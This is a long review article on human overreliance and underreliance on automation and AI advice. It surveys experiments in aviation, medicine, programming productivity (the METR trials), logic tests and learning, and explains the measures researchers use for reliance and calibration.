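### Errors of omission and commission

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick distinguished two errors that automation can cause. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. In an error of commission, they follow the system's advice even though it is wrong.

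In the experiment, 80 students flew a simulated flight with gauges that were always accurate. Some also had a computer aid that alerted them when something needed attention, and they knew it could fail. When the aid missed an event that the gauges showed, students with the aid responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

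Most recent experiments give people wrong advice, so they measure only errors of commission. Errors of omission may be harder to prevent, because a user who carefully examines everything an AI flags can still miss what it doesn't flag. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites a study in which wrong prompts from a computer aid made image readers miss cancers they had found without the aid.

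### Following a robot through smoke

Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) tested whether people would follow a robot in an emergency even after seeing it perform badly. Each of 26 participants followed the robot to a meeting room. For half of them, it first went into the wrong room and drove in circles. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke and set off the fire alarm. When participants came out, the robot was pointing towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also have left through the door they had entered through, which had an exit sign. All 26 followed the robot.

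All 13 people followed the robot that had just got lost, so the true rate of following is very probably above 79%. People clearly relied on the robot, but they may not have trusted it much. It was labelled as an emergency guide, and people may have assumed that whoever ran the building had programmed it with the exits. They had little time to think and no reason to believe that the back exit was dangerous. Some may have guessed that the fire was staged and done what the experiment seemed to require. The experiment also had no comparison group that saw, for example, a cardboard arrow, which people might have followed just as readily.

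A small follow-up is harder to explain away because the robot pointed towards a dark room with furniture partly blocking the doorway, and two of six people still tried to go in. In Georgia Tech's account of the research, one team member says, "We don't know why people trust or don't trust machines."

### Physicians who receive wrong diagnoses

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training on AI and its errors. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

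Physicians with error-free recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed recommendations scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 points. If the errors didn't affect scores for the three patients with sound recommendations, they lowered scores for the other patients by an average of about 28 points. Because both groups had ChatGPT, the trial compares wrong advice with right advice and can't show whether physicians would have done better with no AI.

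An earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found even larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* explains that 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. Inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5% when the suggestion was wrong.

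People sometimes follow wrong advice even when their own reading of the evidence is correct. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists classified breast images and then recommended what to do next. When the AI's risk estimate was wrong but the trainees classified the case correctly, they still changed their recommendation to fit the estimate 19.4% of the time.

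People who agree with an AI's wrong answer might have been wrong without it too, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the AI caused the error. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists diagnosed the same cases with and without AI. When the AI was wrong, their diagnosis matched its error in 93 of 120 observations. Counting all 93 as automation bias could overstate it, because in 81 of them the pathologists had also been wrong without the AI. The other 12 changed from right to wrong. Of all 5,264 diagnoses made with AI, 477 changed from wrong to right. Cases that are hard for the AI are often hard for people too. Researchers who insert errors on purpose can put them in cases that physicians would otherwise get right, so their trials may exaggerate the harm from an AI's natural mistakes.

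### Less accurate and more confident

*The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) cites a finding that people with unreliable AI advice were a third as accurate as people without it, but twice as confident. The finding comes from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

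Researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and let them decline to answer any question. Some participants could ask an AI model, but the researchers had chosen questions that the model nearly always got wrong. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, while those with AI declined 6% of the time.

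The figures for accuracy and confidence come from different sets of participants. Across the experiments without payment for accuracy, people without AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with AI got 9.2%. Only one experiment measured confidence, and in its unpaid groups the average was 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, about two and a half times as high. Part of that gap may arise because people who declined to answer also rated their confidence. But only 17% of the responses without AI were refusals, and even if those all had a confidence of zero, the other responses would average about 36, still far below 76.

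Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants weren't delegating sensibly, because the AI was unreliable. But participants didn't know it was unreliable, and no one told them when an answer was wrong. Newer models that the researchers tried often got all but the hardest question right, so someone used to good chatbots had some reason to expect good answers. The experiments are convincing evidence that wrong advice can replace right answers and raise confidence, but they don't show how often this happens with an AI that is usually right.

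### Whether people notice a bad adviser

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust an AI assistant that is repeatedly wrong. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told which answer to argue for. For some students it argued for the right answer in the first four conversations, and for others it always argued for the wrong one. In the fifth conversation, it disagreed with every student.

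In one experiment, students never learned the correct answers, and the fifth question was one they felt unsure about. On that question, the model persuaded 90% of the students it had helped in the four earlier conversations and 89% of those it had misled in all four. In another experiment, students learned the correct answer after each conversation, and the model persuaded 95% of those it had helped and 61% of those it had misled. Seeing four errors in a row made students more cautious, but the model still persuaded most of them.

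A later experiment used a question that the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. Among students whom the model had always misled, 48% still switched to the wrong answer without feedback, compared with 21% with feedback. The model was instructed to be as convincing as possible in all of this work, and a chatbot that makes an unintentional mistake may defend it less skilfully. When students saw only a one-line hint with the same answer, 17% switched, compared with 42% after a conversation.

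### When people reject good advice

Other experiments have found the opposite error, in which people rely too little on automation. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey reported five studies of "algorithm aversion". Participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, watched a person do so, watched both or watched neither. They then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the person.

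Four years later Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported "algorithm appreciation". They measured how far people moved towards a piece of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. Weight is how far someone moves from their first guess toward the advice, so a person who guesses 100, is advised 200 and settles on 150 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. Professionals who made forecasts regularly gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

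The two findings are compatible because Logg's participants mostly had no record of the algorithm's errors, while Dietvorst's had watched an algorithm make mistakes. Jones and colleagues also found that reliance on the model started high and fell only when students saw evidence of errors. In their last experiment, students followed the model 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time.

Besides the errors people have seen, the type of task affects how much they rely on algorithms. Qi and Wang cite research by Castelo and colleagues, who found that people discounted algorithms on tasks that seem subjective. They also cite Filiz and colleagues, who found that 71% of people chose an algorithm for less serious decisions but only 51% did for serious ones. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) found that people also rely less on an AI when they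 are confident in their own knowledge. The content of the advice can matter too. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people's judgments strayed further from the AI's when it was very confident that someone was lying than when it was equally confident that someone was telling the truth.

The effect of the label "AI" by itself is less clear. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which merely knowing that advice came from an AI led people to rely on it too much. But Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written advice, labelled some of it as coming from an AI, and found that wrong advice reduced their accuracy whatever the label.

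Experts can also do much better than the advice they get. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians how to treat difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Physicians who always followed the AI's recommendation would have chosen the best treatment 31.8% of the time. Those who saw the recommendation chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% without AI, a difference that could be due to chance.

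When the AI's recommendation was poor, many physicians chose a similar but better treatment. Some told the researchers that disagreeing with the AI had made them think harder about the patient. But physicians with AI also showed signs of overreliance. They chose the exact treatment it recommended 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for physicians without AI, and the increase was about the same for good and poor recommendations.

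In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, radiologists gave a second opinion on mammograms that either an AI or a colleague had read first. When the first opinion was wrong, their odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if it came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8%, against 85.0% with a colleague), because the AI's first opinions included more false alarms.

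### When it makes sense to follow a fallible system

People who follow a good system will sometimes follow it into an error, and that can be a price worth paying. Suppose a doctor picks the right one of two diagnoses 75% of the time, an AI does so 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

(0.9 × 0.25) / (0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75) = 75%

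If she can't tell which disagreements are the AI's mistakes, she should always accept the AI's answer. She will then abandon a right answer in 7.5% of all cases, but correct a wrong one in 22.5%.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found a similar rate of harm. They had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images, first alone and then with AI two weeks later. In about 7% of cases, the experts abandoned a correct estimate after the AI gave wrong advice. They were more accurate overall with the AI, so these cases don't prove that they trusted it too much.

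The same reasoning applies to checking. Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure isn't enough to show complacency, because even someone who checks exactly as often as she should will miss some. Qi and Wang model how much checking is worthwhile. A worker has a fixed amount of time. Each project takes some time to set up, and then she decides how long to spend reviewing and correcting the AI's work. A project fails only if the AI gets it wrong and she doesn't fix it:

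chance of failure = (1 − AI's success rate) × e^(−review time)

More review makes each project safer but leaves time for fewer projects. The table shows the formulas' results for a worker who has 100 units of time and needs one unit to set up each project.

| AI's true success rate | Rate the worker believes | Review per project | Projects finished | Successful projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 1.15 | 47 | 32 |
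| 20% | 20% | 0.81 | 55 | 36 |
| 20% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 100 | 50 |

A worker who knows that the AI is right half the time should stop reviewing its work. Half of her projects will fail, but she will complete more good ones than she could in any other way. If she believes the AI is right half the time when it is right only 20% of the time, she will have fewer successes than she would have had without AI. The "scaling paradox" of the title is that a more capable system can reduce what workers achieve if they overrate AI enough. Workers who underrate it still benefit from improvements, but more slowly.

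In the model, a failed project only wastes time. A wrong diagnosis or an invented legal citation can do harm that far outweighs the minutes saved, and then even a much better system is still worth checking. So whether someone relies too much on an AI depends on how much harm an error would do, as well as how often the AI makes one.

### Remedies and what they cost

A remedy has to do more than make people suspicious. If a system is right 95% of the time, its users see 19 right answers for every wrong one. If rejecting a right answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a warning helps only if it raises the rejection rate for wrong answers by more than 19 percentage points for every point it adds to the rate for right answers.

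One well-known idea is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's advice. In 2021 Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people, along with two other ways to slow users down, making them wait for the advice or making them ask for it. As a group, these designs reduced overreliance compared with just showing the AI's suggestion and an explanation. But people rated the most effective designs worst, and those who enjoy thinking hard benefited more.

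Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's does not guarantee that people will avoid overreliance. Everyone in the study by Jones and colleagues had answered the question and rated their confidence before the model changed their minds. Committing first may also be unnecessary. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which clinicians diagnosed patients better with AI than with conventional resources, whether they saw the AI's opinion before or after forming their own.

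Another approach is to warn people about particular answers. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), the team behind the trial in Pakistan, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six patients with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the patients again contained inserted errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

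The trial can't show which of the two cues helped. The traffic light also requires running three more models on every case, and it may work less well in practice. Other models can probably spot an error inserted by a researcher, but they may share the mistakes ChatGPT makes on its own. If they do, a green light could make physicians trust a wrong answer more.

Changing how an AI presents its advice has had mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, physicians diagnosed radiology cases more accurately when the model set out its reasoning step by step than when it gave only an answer. Sivaraman and colleagues expected physicians to think more independently if the AI listed several options, or only treatments to avoid. Physicians chose the best treatment 47.9% of the time when given several options and 42.9% when given only treatments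 to avoid, no better than those without AI. Some found conflicting suggestions frustrating.

Paying people for accuracy helps a little. In the experiment by Marcoccia and colleagues that measured confidence, some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. They asked the AI for advice slightly less often (4.9 times out of 6, against 5.4), and their accuracy rose from 10% to 17%, but they declined only 2% of the time. On these figures, they lost about 6 cents per question, while people without AI lost about 1 cent.

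Telling people the right answer after each decision produced the largest improvement, but in ordinary work they may learn it late or never. People can also misread late feedback. In *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (Parakh and Feigh, 2026), 26 people played a naval strategy game with two AI advisers, one for attack and one for defence. Players saw the result only after a series of decisions, and after a bad game they often blamed the wrong adviser.

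Even prompt, accurate feedback can make people more likely to accept a good system's wrong answers. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues where students began with a confident, correct answer, some students used a model that had been right in all four earlier conversations. When the model then argued for a wrong answer, it persuaded 38% of those who had received no feedback and 67% of those whose feedback had shown that it was right every time.

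## Misjudging how much AI helped

In a study by Jones and colleagues, students relied less on a bad chatbot when someone told them the right answers. People who use AI at work rarely get such feedback on how much it helps them, because they would have to know how the same work would have gone without it. Researchers have the same problem unless they use a sham AI.

A user can misjudge how much time AI saved her, how good the resulting work is, or how well she could do the work alone. She may be right about one of these and wrong about the others. A student who finishes an essay with AI in half the usual time may know this and still overrate the essay, or wrongly think she has learned to write one herself.

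### Programmers who thought AI made them faster

The best-known test of people's beliefs about how much time AI saves them is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), from METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems. The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on large open-source projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed real tasks their projects needed, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. For each task, the researchers then decided at random whether the programmer could use AI.

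The programmers completed 246 tasks of about two hours each. They worked between February and June 2025, mostly with the code editor Cursor Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, so the results concern tools that are now well out of date.

| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 61 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% | 62 minutes |
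| Programmers' forecast | −24% | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 80 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 119 minutes |

After using AI on about half of their tasks, the programmers still thought it had saved them time. They had forecast a 24% reduction in completion time and afterwards estimated a 20% reduction, but the measured change was a 19% increase. Their error had shrunk only from 43 percentage points to 39. The confidence interval for the measured change runs from +2% to +39%, so even if the true increase was only 2%, they overestimated the time saved by 22 points.

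Their forecasts for individual tasks correlated with the actual times at about 0.6, both with and without AI, so they weren't bad at judging time in general. But they misjudged how much difference AI made. Politeness is also an unlikely explanation for the experts' forecasts, because the researchers offered them $50 or more for accuracy.

Programmers in the trial did each task only once, with or without AI, so they never saw how long it would have taken the other way. Comparing different tasks wouldn't have helped them much. Suppose task times have a mean of two hours and a standard deviation of two hours. With eight tasks in each condition, about the number each programmer did in the trial, the difference between the averages would have a standard error of about one hour, or 50% of the mean, which is too large for anyone to notice a 19% slowdown.

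That explains why the programmers missed the slowdown, but not why they thought they had been faster. They may have just kept their original expectation. They may also have mistaken ease for speed, since some said that working with AI took less effort. Screen recordings show that when the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting, reviewing the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Becker and colleagues consider the evidence for this second explanation unclear.

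The researchers also warn against generalizing from the slowdown. These programmers knew their projects very well, and the projects were large and old and had strict quality standards, all of which left less room for AI to help. Someone starting a small program from scratch might have saved a lot of time with the same tools.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. In February 2026 it reported that the data were no longer a reliable measure of how much AI was helping, largely because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants told METR that they were holding some tasks back from the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours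 but that would take 20 hours without it.

Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take two hours by hand. AI would shorten eight of them by 5% and the other two by 75%. Across all ten, it would save 3.8 of 20 hours, or 19%. If she keeps those two tasks out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 5%.

METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier. Some participants ran several AI agents at once and did other work while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long a task had taken. One participant never completed any of the tasks they had to do without AI.

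With those problems, the returning programmers took an estimated 18% less time when they could use AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include no effect.

These results are easy to read backwards because METR reports a "speedup of −18%", where the minus sign means less time. The estimate for the original group moved from 19% more time in the first trial to 18% less, but *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI programming tools, describes it as "essentially unchanged".

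METR thinks the true savings were probably larger than these estimates, and that AI probably sped programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It bases this partly on conversations with participants and calls its own data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The refusals aren't proof of a large benefit, because a person who wrongly believes that AI saves her time will be just as reluctant to give it up. People may also want to keep using AI for other reasons. A programmer from the first trial hesitated to join the second because "I really like using AI!"

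A false belief can also become true without anyone revising it. If a programmer thought in spring 2025 that AI cut her time by 20%, and never changed her mind, her estimate would have been 39 percentage points too high at first but close to METR's estimate for the returning group by the end of the year.

### What technical workers report

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so researchers often ask people how much AI helps them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, between February and April 2026. The median respondent thought AI made them three times as fast. METR also asked three questions about the value of their work, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times its value without AI.

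Speed and value can differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. Suppose a researcher spends 36 hours of a 40-hour week on her usual work, at her usual pace. She spends the other four having AI build a dashboard that would have taken her 40 hours by hand, which she would never have spent on it. Without AI, the same output would have taken 76 hours, so she can truthfully report working 1.9 times as fast. But if the dashboard is worth no more than four hours of her usual work, AI hasn't increased the value of her week.

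Even the questions about value may lead to overestimates. METR looked closely at seven people who reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more of these questions. Only two had public work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported smaller gains than any other group in the survey. Knowing about the first trial may have made them more accurate, or it may have made them too sceptical. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation.

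The survey doesn't show how large the error is, because METR didn't measwhat any of these people achieved without AI. METR designed two of the questions about value to give matching answers, but the answers differed noticeably. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and they may be unusually keen on AI. We can't correct the results by subtracting the 39-point error from the first trial, because that figure came from 16 people using older tools. METR knows of no other study that compares self-reported and measured time savings for the same people.

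The respondents also thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR's first trial was under way. That doesn't contradict the slowdown found in the trial, because the respondents were different people doing different work, and they were looking back a year later.

### When asking takes longer than doing

A larger set of experiments, reported in *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), tested beliefs about much smaller tasks. The three preregistered studies had 2,691 participants in total and used 24 tasks that people can do alone in under five minutes, such as adding 27 and 56, naming an Olympic medallist and summarizing a short text.

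In the second study, 600 people predicted how long such tasks would take them alone and with help. Some imagined help from an AI, and the rest from another person. The researchers randomly assigned another 1,001 people to do the tasks either alone or with at least one GPT-4o prompt per task.

| | Predicted time | Actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
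| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People estimated their unaided time well, but tasks with AI took twice as long as they predicted. This was mainly because of prompting, which took 48.7 seconds on average, more than people had predicted for the whole task. The actual saving of 7.5 seconds could have been due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people 10 seconds slower.

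Participants also expected AI to save them much more time than human help would. Those who imagined help from a person the researchers described as highly intelligent expected to save only about 11 seconds.

People who used AI did rate their effort lower, by 0.62 points on a 7-point scale, though the predicted reduction was 0.90. So people can be right that AI makes a task easier but wrong that it makes the task faster. This fits the suggestion that the programmers in METR's study confused ease with speed.

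Many people also used AI more than a separate group had predicted for themselves. In the first study, people who could choose whether to use AI did so on 47% of tasks, while the group making predictions had said they would prefer it for 33%. Almost nobody in that group wanted AI to work out which day comes two days after Monday, but 21% of those who faced the question used it. The chatbot was right below the answer box, and some people used it only to check an answer or out of curiosity.

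The third study tested whether experience makes people choose better. Some of the 592 participants first did two tasks with AI, some did two alone, and some only filled in a personality questionnaire. Everyone then did two easy tasks with AI available. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5% of these tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had started alone. Those who had started alone didn't use AI less than the questionnaire group, so the gap came from the people who had started with AI.

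Participants who had started with AI also agreed less strongly that the easy tasks were faster to do alone. The difference was only about a third of a point on a 7-point scale, and people generally still agreed. Many therefore used AI without being convinced it was faster. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that these participants may simply have kept working the way they started.

These results apply to tasks where AI can save little time. In the same study, AI saved 81 seconds on editing a longer text and 89 seconds on writing a longer product review. The study also put AI at a disadvantage by making people in the AI group prompt it even to add two numbers, which an ordinary user could do without it. The predictions and the actual times came mostly from different people, so the study measures the error of a group, not of any individual.

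### Overrating work done with AI

AI may improve someone's work even if it saves them no time. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) tested whether people know how good their AI-assisted work is. In their first study, 246 Americans answered 20 LSAT-style logic questions with the help of ChatGPT-4o. On average, they got 13.0 right but thought they had got 16.5 right. An earlier sample of people who answered the same questions without AI averaged 9.5.

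Participants were no more cautious after using the AI than before they started, when they had expected to get 16.0 right. They also thought ChatGPT would have got 17.7 right by itself, but it averaged 13.65, slightly more than the average participant.

This could suggest that AI makes people overconfident. The second study, with 452 people, is a better test because it included a group without AI. The researchers also promised extra pay for accurate estimates.

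| | Actual score | Estimated score | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 13.3 | 17.1 | +3.8 |
| Without AI | 9.7 | 13.6 | +3.9 |
| Difference between the groups | 3.6 | 3.5 | −0.1 |

People with AI and people without it overrated their scores by almost the same amount. They were also about equally poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones (a discrimination of 0.62 with AI and 0.61 without, where 0.5 is chance). The AI raised scores and estimates by similar amounts, so in this comparison people who used it overrated their work but not how much the AI helped. The headline of a news item about the paper from HIIT, a Finnish research institute, is therefore misleading: *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*.

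People may still overrate AI's contribution when they imagine working without it. In the first study, participants thought they would have got 11.6 right without AI, which implies a gain of 4.9 points. The gain was about 3.5 points compared with the earlier sample, but the two samples may have differed in ability, and the earlier one had no AI users for comparison.

Knowing more about AI didn't seem to help. In the first study, people who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores slightly more (r = 0.21). The correlation was almost the same in the second study, and it accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how much people overestimated. The studies can't show that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in HIIT's article that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". Participants rated their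 own literacy, and people who think highly of their knowledge may also think highly of their test scores.

Welsch also suggests that people would judge themselves better if they prompted the AI more than once per question, because most accepted its first answer. The researchers didn't test this. Participants in the first study wrote 11,944 prompts for 4,920 questions, an average of 2.4 per question, so some must have prompted several times.

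Whether people overestimate or underestimate their scores also depends on which model they use. GPT-5 got nearly every LSAT question right in Ku's tests. A person who copied its answers would probably score 19 or 20 on a test like this one, so if she guessed 16.5, she would be underestimating her score.

### What people can do without the AI

A score achieved with AI help is a poor guide to unaided skill, because the AI contributes to the score. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly a thousand school students practised maths over a term. Those with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot did 48% better in practice than students without one, but 17% worse in a later exam without AI. Practice scores rose by 127% with a version designed to protect learning, and students avoided much of the later loss.

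*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports that the students with the ordinary chatbot didn't realize it had made them do worse. A student who takes her practice score as a measure of her own ability will easily make this mistake. An AI's tone might also contribute. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* cites an experiment by Li and colleagues in which people who worked with a confident AI became more confident in their own judgment, and stayed that way after the AI was gone.

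But Maier and colleagues found the opposite error in their own experiment in August 2026. Their 704 British participants practised on ten fraction problems, and most could ask an AI for help. They then predicted how many of six new problems they would solve without AI. On average, participants in every group solved more than they had predicted.

| Practice condition | Average score out of 6 | Signed error of the prediction |
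|---|---|---|
| No AI | 3.9 | −0.93 |
| AI | 3.7 | −0.53 |
| AI with feedback about its use | 4.0 | −0.60 |
| AI with points for using it less | 3.5 | −0.68 |
| AI with feedback and points | 3.8 | −0.55 |

People who practised with the ordinary AI got 77% of the practice problems right. If they had expected to do as well on the test, they would have predicted 4.6 correct answers out of six, which would have been too high. Instead, they predicted about 3.2. The group without AI underrated itself somewhat more, but the differences between the groups' errors weren't reliable.

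The fractions experiment gave people more reason to be careful than the LSAT study did. The researchers warned them that they would have no AI in the test and showed them the correct solution after every practice problem. The AI gave a complete answer only if they asked for one, and fewer than 40% of those with the ordinary version ever asked. These participants also predicted how they would do on a test they hadn't taken, whereas the LSAT participants estimated a score they had already earned. In both experiments, people without AI made the same kind of error as people with it, so the task and the way the researchers asked about it may matter more than the AI.

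In the fractions experiment, people received feedback after each problem on how much of the work they had handed to the AI and what that meant for their practice. The feedback roughly halved the odds that they would ask for a complete answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised their odds of solving a test problem by about half (1.51). The evidence for both effects is modest. The 95% interval for the test result runs from 0.98 to 2.33, and the result is statistically significant only because the researchers had committed to a one-sided test.

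Their predictions didn't become reliably more accurate. If the effect on scores is real, people can learn to use AI in a way that gives them more practice without getting better at judging their own skill. Offering points for using the AI less made people ask for less help overall but had no reliable effect on complete answers or test scores.

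## How the gap is measured, and how a measurement can mislead

Most of the errors described so far are signed errors, meaning a belief minus a measured value. Researchers also use other measures, and the same person can look careful or careless depending on the measure.

Suppose an AI checks 100 X-rays for fractures. It gets 80 right, but a doctor who uses it believes it gets 90 right. She follows it in 76 of the 80 cases where it is right and in 14 of the 20 where it is wrong.

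signed error = 90 − 80 = +10 points

overreliance = 14/20 = 70%

underreliance = 4/80 = 5%

A person can have a high overreliance rate and still be more accurate than the AI. Suppose an AI diagnoses 100 X-rays and gets 80 right. A doctor accepts 76 of the 80 correct diagnoses and 14 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance rate is 70%. Each X-ray has only two possible answers, so she is right about the 6 cases where she rejects a wrong diagnosis. She ends up with 76 + 6 = 82 correct diagnoses, two more than if she had always followed the AI.

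### What the doctor would have answered anyway

These figures don't show whether the AI caused any of her mistakes. To find out, researchers have to ask for her answer before she sees the AI's. Suppose she gets 70 of the X-rays right on her own.

| Her first answer | AI's answer | Her final answer | Cases | Label based on the final answer | Label based on disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
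| Right | Right | Right | 60 | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 16 | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 4 | Underreliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 6 | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 4 | Overreliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Overreliance | Not counted |

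In 10 of the 14 cases of overreliance, she had already made the same mistake. The AI misled her only four times.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on this kind of decision. Ten judged reliance by the final answer. Another ten used a method that Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed in 2023, which counts only the cases where the person and the AI initially disagree. The doctor switched to the AI's answer in 16 of the 20 cases where she was wrong and the AI was right, so her "relative AI reliance" is 80%. She kept her own answer in 6 of the 10 cases where she was right and the AI was wrong, so her "relative self-reliance" is 60%.

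A second doctor might correctly answer all 20 of the cases the AI gets wrong on his own, then switch to the AI's answer in 14 of them. His overreliance would also be 70%, but his relative self-reliance would be only 30%.

The remaining two experiments counted a change from a wrong answer to a right one as "beneficial over-reliance", so readers can't compare rates across papers without checking the definitions. Some papers report only how often people agree with the AI (90% for the first doctor) or change their answer (20%), and neither figure shows whether the advice was good. Asking people for a first answer may also change the behaviour researchers want to measure, since it is one technique for reducing overreliance.

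### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose the doctor also rates her confidence in each of the AI's answers. She gives 95% to the 90 answers she follows and 45% to the 10 she rejects, so her average confidence is 90%. Her signed error is her average confidence minus the share of answers that are right, which is still +10 points.

As a formula, the calibration error described earlier is

calibration error = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × |confidenceₖ − accuracyₖ|

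Here nₖ is the number of answers in confidence group k, and N is the total. The doctor has two groups, so her calibration error is

0.9 × |0.95 − 76/90| + 0.1 × |0.45 − 4/10| = 0.10

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC). The curve shows how many right and wrong answers a person would accept as she lowers the confidence she requires. The area under it is the chance that a right answer outranks a wrong one, with ties counting as half:

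AUC = P(right rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

There are 80 × 20 = 1,600 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The doctor rates the right answer higher in 76 × 6 = 456 pairs and gives both the same rating in 1,088. Ties count as half, so her AUC is (456 + 544)/1,600 = 0.625, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

Other users of the same AI show how far these measures can diverge.

| Confidence ratings | Signed error | Calibration error | AUC |
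|---|---|---|---|
| The doctor's | +10 points | 0.10 | 0.625 |
| 80% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 100% for 80 answers picked at random, 0% for the rest | 0 | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| 60% for every right answer, 50% for every wrong one | −22 points | 0.42 | 1 |

The user who says "80%" every time has no average error and perfect calibration, but her ratings can't help her find the 20 mistakes. The user in the last row badly underrates the AI, yet he could get every case right by rejecting the answers he rates at 50%.

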